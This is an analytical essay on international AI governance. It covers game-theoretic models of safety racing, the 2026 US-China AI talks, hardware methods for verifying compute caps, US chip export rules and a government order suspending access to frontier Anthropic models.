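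Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag by working inside a company and reporting on its unreleased models. In the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers who know more about one another may spend less on safety, but each developer makes a single choice and can't respond to the others. Knowing that a rival is close behind can then only add to the pressure to spend less on safety. When developers can respond, the same knowledge lets them punish a rival that cheats. Real developers can respond, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result, though they may do so slowly once they have committed billions of dollars to a training run.

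The model has only two firms, and more would probably make pacing harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed. The paper also identifies three obstacles to restraint: developers' impatience, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, and the competition to be first. A pact between companies could ease the competition to be first, but it would not make them more patient.

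### The limits that states set

Many scholars would object that companies have only as much freedom as governments leave them. Eden (2000) observes that although a multinational operates across borders and a state is confined to its own territory, the state gives the company its legal standing. Abbott and Snidal point out that no private scheme is entirely private, because its members all operate under some state's law. In Green's random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, states regularly delegated to private agents but kept them under careful control.

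DuPont's history also supports this objection, since a company that supports regulation out of self-interest still needs governments to impose it. DuPont cut its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. It could profit from the substitutes only because governments made CFCs scarce.

Governments can also change the conditions under which companies compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If public research raised g from 0.6 to 0.8, the two thresholds in the example would fall to 0.04 and 0.06. Two firms facing a risk of 0.05 could then sustain pacing, whereas before they could only race. A government could also order its developers to slow down, which no rival company can do.

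The objection is right that governments have the final authority, but it explains less about how they use it. American and French officials had the legal power to ban HCFCs as early as ICI's home government wanted, but they relied on producers who had invested in those chemicals to tell them what was feasible. An AI regulator that learns about unreleased models only from their developers would be in the same position. It could set any limit, but most of what it knew about where to set it would come from the companies.

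## What has kept the United States and China from a deeper agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither publicly accepted a limit on compute, an inspection or a duty to test any model. Poor verification, disputed terms and fear of falling behind could each explain why they stopped there, and each would produce a different pattern in the talks.

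| Explanation | Where talks would stall | What would restart them |
|---|---|---|
| Poor verification | On inspections: who may enter a data centre, and what they may see | A way of checking that both sides trust |
| Disputed terms | On chips, the level of a cap, or whose tests count | A trade, such as chips for inspections |
| Fear of falling behind | Before anyone proposes a limit, because the leader would refuse even a verified one | A smaller lead, or a greater shared danger |

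Even an equal compute cap would cost the leader its lead, so a government that minds gaps, as in Grieco's formula, could refuse it.

It isn't clear that both governments want a deeper agreement, even if they could verify compliance and settle the disputed terms. On the day formal talks opened in September, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

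### Why a long future helps and hurts

Fearon's 1998 model treats cooperation as two stages. Governments first bargain over which deal to adopt, and each holds out, hoping the other will give in. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated game in which either could cheat. A long future makes cheating less attractive, as in the repeated testing game, but it also makes holding out more attractive, because whoever wins better terms enjoys them for longer.

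The payoffs from the standards game show how large the second effect can be. Suppose each country gets 4 a year under its own standard, 2 a year under its rival's and 1 a year with no common standard. While a country holds out, it gets 1 a year less than if it conceded. If its rival concedes, it gets 2 a year more than if it had conceded itself. That gain is permanent, so it is worth 2/r today at a discount rate of r.

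When neither side can tell who will give in first, the standoff reaches an equilibrium in which each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If the rival concedes at a rate of h per year, this requires h × 2/r = 1, so h = r/2. Since either side may concede at that rate, the combined rate is r and the standoff lasts 1/r years on average. The waiting uses up everything the winner hoped to gain, so on average each government does no better than if it had conceded on the first day.

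The other half of the explanation comes from the testing game. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperation in that game survives if cheating is detected within about 0.69/r years, where r is the annual discount rate.

| Discount rate per year | Longest detection lag that still deters cheating | Average standoff over terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 25% | 2.8 years | 4 years |
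| 50% | 1.4 years | 2 years |

The numbers of years in the table depend on invented payoffs, but the two columns would rise and fall together with other payoffs too. Better inspections therefore can't fix every failure to agree, because two patient governments might trust each other to keep a treaty and still spend a decade arguing over its terms.

A temporary agreement lowers the stakes. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a two-year deal would take about 1.8 years to settle, compared with ten years for a permanent one. But the parties would have to bargain again each time a deal expired, so they would spend nearly half their time without one.

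Fearon's argument also helps outsiders interpret negotiations. Governments have little reason to bargain hard over a deal they expect to collapse, so if Washington and Beijing fought for years over the exact level of a compute cap, that would be evidence that they thought a cap could hold. If they never discuss one, the obstacle is probably verification or the desire to be ahead in AI.

### How far verification has come

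Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted twenty hardware methods by how close they are to use, from deployable today to speculative. The methods a treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are the least mature. The table gives the ratings for five ways of monitoring compute.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
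|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Deployable now | Misses machines that a company or army owns itself |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable where operators cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Near-term | Customers can split their work among several providers |
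| Power monitoring | That a large data centre is running | Deployable for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

The workload classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model when nobody was trying to fool them. At that rate, inspectors who screened 1,000 jobs would misjudge about 50, and each mistake could start a dispute between rivals.

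A meter inside the chip would take up little room. Ansari describes one design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers built those counters for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them.

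Time is the bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms started at the beginning of 2027, the system would be ready between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. By then China may make many more of its own chips, and watching the few factories that inspectors could watch today may no longer be enough.

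Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. This could expose a chip smuggled to another continent, but it can't show what the chip is computing, and it doesn't work on a chip that is disconnected from the internet.

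Registries and inspections would have to cover the rest. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international body to keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They focus mainly on a device they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a second processor sealed in with the AI chip. It would monitor the chip and either prove to outsiders that the chip had followed the rules or stop it from breaking them.

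Each major bloc would keep a representative at the factories that make these processors. Inspectors would also closely examine about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, rising to 95 per cent for 3,000 devices. Sampling would offer far less protection against theft, because a thief might need to tamper with only one device to copy a powerful model.

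The two countries would also have to agree on who designs the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American design on trust. They suggest fitting two processors, one from each bloc, so that the device locks if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, a modest price for avoiding a dispute over whose design to trust.

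Today's methods are not good enough for a precise, worldwide compute cap. A much less demanding agreement would have the United States and China exchange lists of their largest data centres and let each other's inspectors confirm that the buildings exist.

### What it would take for the leader to join

Verification deals with cheating after a treaty begins. Aarne and Petrie also ask whether a country that is ahead would sign in the first place. In their model, a lasting agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race safely is worth w, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is a country's chance of winning if it doesn't, racing is worth w(1 − d)q. A country joins if

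w(1 − d)q < 1

The same inequality determines whether a country later cheats, where q is now its chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. Fast detection keeps q close to one half when the two countries are evenly matched. Aarne and Petrie consider w = 1.5 and d = 0.1 reasonable. With those values, an agreement holds as long as the cheating country's chance of winning stays below 74 per cent.

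They write that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning may find it worthwhile to join. With their own example values, which include a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would not, because racing is worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and joining is worth 1. The leader would join if it put the risk above about 17 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, the value of racing falls to 0.96.

At a risk of 10 per cent, the agreement can still be saved because the laggard has much to gain from it. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard. Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard could offer the leader concessions. If value can pass between them without loss, the laggard could give up slightly more than 0.08, perhaps by accepting a lower cap than the leader's, and keep almost 0.92.

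| Value of winning (w) | Risk of catastrophe (d) | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Both join on equal terms |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | The leader joins for a small concession |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | The leader joins for a large concession |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.54 | No concession is enough |

In the last row, racing is worth more to the leader than the whole agreement is worth to both countries together (2). This is the strongest form of the fear of falling behind, and even perfect inspections and generous terms make no difference. In the rows where the leader wants a concession, the dispute would be over terms. The result depends on how much a government thinks victory is worth (w). Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, and say that a state which valued extra territory and resources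 in proportion to their size might put w between 2 and 10.

Concessions also make a treaty harder to keep. A laggard that keeps only 0.92 would be tempted to cheat if doing so gave it a 68 per cent chance of winning, compared with 74 per cent under equal terms. The leader may also want a concession of more than 0.08, since breaking the agreement first could raise its chance of winning above 80 per cent.

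Assuming that defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes an agreement look more attractive than it should. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race without a catastrophe were worth 0.3, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the laggard, so both would demand better terms.

### Three summits

Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start one. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement a few days later in two sentences that gave no agenda or date (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

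Bessent said that month the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that officials still had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. Beijing wanted technical exchanges rather than political ones. Bessent raised the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, about four months after the first summit.

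That visit produced two official texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), quotes both. The White House announced that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, and would hold their next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, the two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue that would meet "in November 2026". In both texts, the countries promise a channel for incidents.

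The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using "artificial intelligence".

Both clauses have gaps that matter more than these differences. Neither defines an incident or mentions testing, compute or inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

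Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's full list of results, in which AI is seventh of eight. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi saying that the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, which is not on the list.

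By mid-November the channel was still not working. Officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would work out how to warn each other of safety problems. He also expected them to exchange testing practices, which is the closest either government came to addressing testing.

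The leaders met for an hour on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had long opposed regulating it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Bessent's account of the understanding on military AI was more specific but still imprecise. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Chinese state media reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Xinhua quotation of Xi in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention weapons.

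Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### What rivals can safely share

The two governments picked roughly the topics that researchers had suggested. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opening to do harm. They concluded that researching verification and developing shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

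An exchange of testing practices fits that description if it stays general. Two laboratories can compare how they record a test or how many attempts they give a model without revealing much. A detailed test of whether a model can help with bioweapons is more sensitive to share, because a reader may learn from the questions which steps are hard.

Joint research on verification would be just as suitable by this reasoning, and it would address one of the obstacles to a deeper agreement, but neither government mentioned it in its announcement. If poor verification were the main thing holding the two governments back, they would have a strong reason to start with this research.

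### Which explanation fits best

Neither government had publicly proposed anything to inspect, so nothing either published in 2026 shows the talks stalling on inspections. Poor verification may still have held them back, because officials who believe that nobody could check a compute cap may never suggest one. But it doesn't explain the absence of first steps that could already be verified, such as a list of large data centres that satellites and visitors could confirm. The leaders also reached their understanding on military decisions even though no inspector can see whether a commander considered a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. They probably agreed to it because it required little of them.

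There is a stronger case that disputed terms have prevented a deeper agreement. China wants looser limits on advanced chips, and the United States has tightened them. When Washington and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings. But the AI talks continued despite the dispute over chips, even in the week of the new chip rule. Neither side publicly offered to exchange chips for safety commitments, and the long standoff over terms that Fearon describes would require some terms to have been proposed.

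Fear of falling behind fits the American side best. Bessent told CNBC, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins", which amounts to giving w a very high value. Bessent defended the understanding on military decisions by saying it had nothing to do with competition, but he described defence against hackers as part of the race, arguing that dangerous Chinese models made it essential for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. An administration that thinks this way will discuss only subjects that don't threaten its lead.

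Politicians also say such things to please voters, so the quotations are weaker evidence than a refusal would be. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". That condition sounds as much like concern for American companies as fear of China.

The explanation works less well for China. A country that is behind should welcome an equal cap, which would hold back the leader more than the follower. If Beijing shares Trump's view of who is winning, it should have asked for one, but the Chinese texts from the three summits contain no such request. Beijing may not believe that the danger justifies a cap, may expect to catch up soon, or may object to inspectors more than to being behind.

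Confidence in a lead seems to make a government more open to shallow talks but less open to deeper ones. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Trump's belief in the American lead gave him more room to approve discussions, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Aarne and Petrie's condition gives one reason. A government that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning has little reason to stop competing, even if it is willing to talk.

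A direct test of these explanations would be to offer a deal that is easy to verify and favours neither side. For example, each country could let the other's inspectors into the same number of declared data centres, with no limit on training. If Washington refused, it would be hard to argue that poor verification or disputed terms were the main obstacle. If Beijing agreed only in return for chips, the dispute over terms would be a more likely explanation.

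Changes in the American lead would also help show what has prevented a deeper agreement. At even odds, racing is worth 0.68 in Aarne and Petrie's example, and both countries would sign. If Chinese models drew level and Washington then became more willing to accept limits, without any new method of inspection, its wish to stay ahead would have been the main obstacle. If Washington became more willing only after engineers had built a chip meter that both countries trusted, verification would have mattered more than the record so far suggests.

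## How chips and model access have been divided

Trump and Xi kept chips out of their AI talks, but the US government continued to decide who could buy them. Those decisions test Krasner's claim that power determines who gets what. The United States is home to the company that designs most AI chips, hosts most of the known computing capacity, and has laws for licensing exports. If Krasner is right, American companies should get the best terms, and countries that control another part of the supply chain should do better than those that don't.

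### Where the compute is

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses October 2025 figures to compare countries in H100 equivalents, which count each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance.

| | H100 equivalents | Share of these three |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 77.7% |
| China | 231,000 | 16.6% |
| G7 countries other than the US | 79,000 | 5.7% |

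By one estimate, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The estimate is based on Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers, which records the large clusters that researchers can find and the country where each is located. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2025 that the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. The shares are therefore more useful than the totals, but they are accurate only if the missing machines are distributed across countries in the same way as the known ones. That is doubtful for China, where companies have good reason to keep quiet about their chips.

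Higher spending could explain much of American dominance in compute, so that dominance alone is not evidence for Krasner's argument. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio in compute is 4.7 to one. Export controls may explain the difference by making compute more expensive in China, but gaps in the data may also explain it.

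A count by location also does not show who uses the machines. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia add to Malaysia's total. Sales records are no more reliable. According to 2025 statistics in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there.

China's total could also change quickly. The US approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from a US House committee described in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. That is almost four times the Chinese figure in the table, but approved chips may never ship, so it is an upper limit on what those licences added.

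### Chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states gain power from central positions in economic networks. Traffic in these networks tends to concentrate in a few hubs because, for example, banks join the payment system that other banks already use. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

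Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman add that a state needs more than a large economy to exploit a hub like SWIFT. It also needs legal authority over the hub and officials able to use it.

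The United States has both for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, claims authority even over some goods made abroad with American technology. The bureau's *News and Updates* describes a 2026 settlement in which Bosch, a German company, agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei.

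A chokepoint can lose its value because its targets look for ways around it. Suppose obeying the hub state costs a country 10 a year and doing without the hub costs 25, so the country obeys. If the country develops substitutes that cut the cost of doing without by 20 per cent a year, that cost falls to about 8 after five years, and the threat stops working. If a complete cut-off makes the country work faster, and the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, the threat lasts only three years. This gives the hub state a reason to keep selling something, and it is one argument for letting China buy good American chips but not the best.

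### One rule for the world, then separate deals

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set terms for every country at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* expanded the controls on chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.)

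The rule effectively sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Poland, were each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though approved companies could exceed the cap.

The top tier included Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which all make products the chip industry depends on. That fits the power view. But the tier also included Ireland and New Zealand, which have no comparable influence over the industry, so trust and old alliances must also have mattered.

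In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books until November 2026 without replacing it. During those eighteen months, data centres multiplied in South-East Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the same chips.

The United States turned to separate deals with individual countries. As the stronger side, it could ask each country for whatever that country had to offer, rather than giving every country in a tier the same terms. The Gulf states had money, energy and military bases. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, an Emirati one, allowing each to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

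In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the Emirates still better terms, approving their government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without licences. In return the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their own AI investments with investments in American data centres. The official announcement also cites their support for American military operations and their commitment to stop chips from being diverted to others.

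Singapore has an economy of similar size but got stricter terms four months later, although it had attended the first summit of Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. The group's declaration sets out shared aims but does not promise any member a number of chips. Attending the summit evidently helped a country less than having something specific that Washington wanted.

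### Selling to China by ratio

The US government also sought a share of the proceeds from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25 per cent.

The official rule that followed does not require such a payment. Trump instead imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on these chips in the same week, with exemptions for most American uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan have to be imported into the country first. This arrangement avoids a legal problem, since the US Constitution forbids taxes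 on exports.

Under the rule, officials review each licence application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders and that the buyer will keep unauthorised users out. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

Under this cap, a company that ships 600,000 units of a chip to American customers may ship up to 300,000 to China. A government concerned about its rival's relative gains, as in Grieco's formula, can accept the sale because its own side always gets at least twice as many. But two to one is much more favorable to China than the 4.7 to one in the October 2025 figures, so if China bought up to the limit and nothing else changed, its share of the world's compute would rise. American customers can also buy newer chips, which limits how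 far China could catch up this way.

The rule made it easier for a Chinese company to get H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, because officials would still refuse licences by default for its facilities in most other countries.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The rule that closed most of this route has two main parts, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes only one. It presents the measure as a way to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The other part requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains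 that companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

The control on renting applies worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the optimistic speeds used earlier for the draft superintelligence agreement, that many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft would ban training, in about 15 days, and 10^25 in five months. The rule therefore slows the training of frontier models on rented chips but still allows much other work.

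The rule adds together data centres that share computing work, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the limit by renting just under it in several places. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*. The exemption's effect depends largely on how officials interpret it, because Alibaba and ByteDance run such businesses and also train advanced models.

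The exemption for American companies matters most for the division of gains. Suppose Amazon and a Malaysian company plan identical data centres in Malaysia. Amazon's supplier only has to report the shipment, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence, so customers in a hurry will go to Amazon. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expected delays of months for companies with Chinese links, and said lenders hold back when the chips' arrival date is uncertain.

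As with the Basel accord, the rule has a real shared purpose but also moves business towards the country that wrote it. Officials could correctly answer that American companies are easier to prosecute. But a Malaysian company can't earn the exemption however carefully it checks its customers. It can only apply for a licence, and Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials will also weigh the Malaysian government's export controls and cooperation with American enforcement.

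The governments concerned hardly resisted. Malaysia's trade minister said its data centres should comply. Singapore's prime minister said his government knew exactly where chips in the country were in use and could help American officials check. Singapore's ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for local companies, in a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The chokepoint effect also produced the panopticon effect here, since a threat to its chip supply led Singapore to offer information.

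The United States has less secure legal authority over renting out chips than over selling them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, and that it had backed a bill to widen its powers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the bureau now says such services have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies that had been selling them. If a court disagreed with the bureau, the United States would still have the chips but would lose some of the authority that Farrell and Newman consider essential.

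### Who may use the best models

Model access is more useful than chips for making threats, because a developer can immediately switch off a model on its own servers, whereas a government that regrets selling a chip has to find it and get it back.

At first, Anthropic itself decided who could use its most capable models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. About 200 organisations had access by June, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less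 than three months earlier the company had thought no safeguards were good enough for a public release.

Three days later the government took over the decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

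The order made no exception for allies. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Americans, whom the order was meant to favour, also lost access at first, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and turned both models off for all customers.

The order in which access returned fits the power view better. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, while foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

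Anthropic also made concessions, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models, notice of serious misuse, and computing power for official tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to bring the model back online. The government again gained information through its control over access.

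The reason for the order is less clear than its effect. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, says the technique exposed no capabilities that weaker models lack. The Next Web also mentions reported fears about a group linked to China, but those reports rely on anonymous sources.

### What sharing would involve

Abecassis and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that countries without frontier models must either adopt American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can cut off, or fall behind. They propose a joint project among middle-sized economies.

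Benefit sharing is another possible remedy. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices. The aims might be economic development, technological independence or diplomatic advantage, and some options serve a given aim better than others. The table divides compute and model access into narrower options and lists the risks to each side together.

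| What a country gets | Risk to the provider | Risk to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its own soil | Resale to a rival, or a new competitor | Chips age, and the provider may refuse to replace them |
| Reserved computing time abroad | Dangerous training hidden among ordinary work | The provider can end the service |
| Use of a closed model | Misuse by people who get past the safeguards | A cut-off, and sensitive data on foreign servers |
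| A model it can download | Nobody can recall it | The model may be well behind the frontier |
| Money | Opposition from taxpayers or shareholders | No technical independence |

The more independence a benefit gives the recipient, the less control the provider keeps. A powerful provider will therefore tend to offer access to a closed model before it offers chips, while a cautious recipient will want chips first.

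Access to a model can be worth far less if the provider can revoke it. Suppose a country values a model at 20 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Permanent access is worth 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200. If there is a 30 per cent chance each year that the provider will cut the country off for good, access is worth only 20/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 54. Owning chips does not fully solve the problem, because chips that lost 30 per cent of their usefulness each year and were not replaced would be worth the same 54.

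A treaty could offer AI benefits to countries that accept a compute cap. If the provider can withdraw access, it can punish countries that cheat, but the offer also gives countries only a weak reason to join. The treaty could make the offer more reliable by listing the only grounds for withdrawal and letting someone other than the provider decide whether they apply. The June order neither limits the grounds in this way nor gives the decision to anyone other than the provider.

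### Where power explains the division

| Outcome | Does power explain it? |
|---|---|
| American-owned companies avoid the five-country licence | Yes, though they are also easier to police |
| Chip-making partners got the top tier in January 2025 | Partly, since allies without leverage got it too |
| The Emirates did better than Singapore | Only if power includes having something Washington wants |
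| American organisations regained Mythos 5 first | Yes |
| The US suspended a new export rule after China restricted minerals | Yes, but the power was China's |
| Chinese companies rented chips abroad for eighteen months | No |
| Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies | Not by American power alone |

China's minerals gave it some leverage over US export controls. On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced wide new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each side then suspended its new measure for a year. Washington suspended its rule within six weeks of issuing it, despite having said that it would end a "significant loophole". The US kept its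 controls on the best chips, so China's leverage changed only a secondary part of the restrictions.

China could also decline what Washington offered. After the United States cleared the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, for sale in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Offering chips gives the seller little influence over a government that would rather accept a shortage while its own industry grows.

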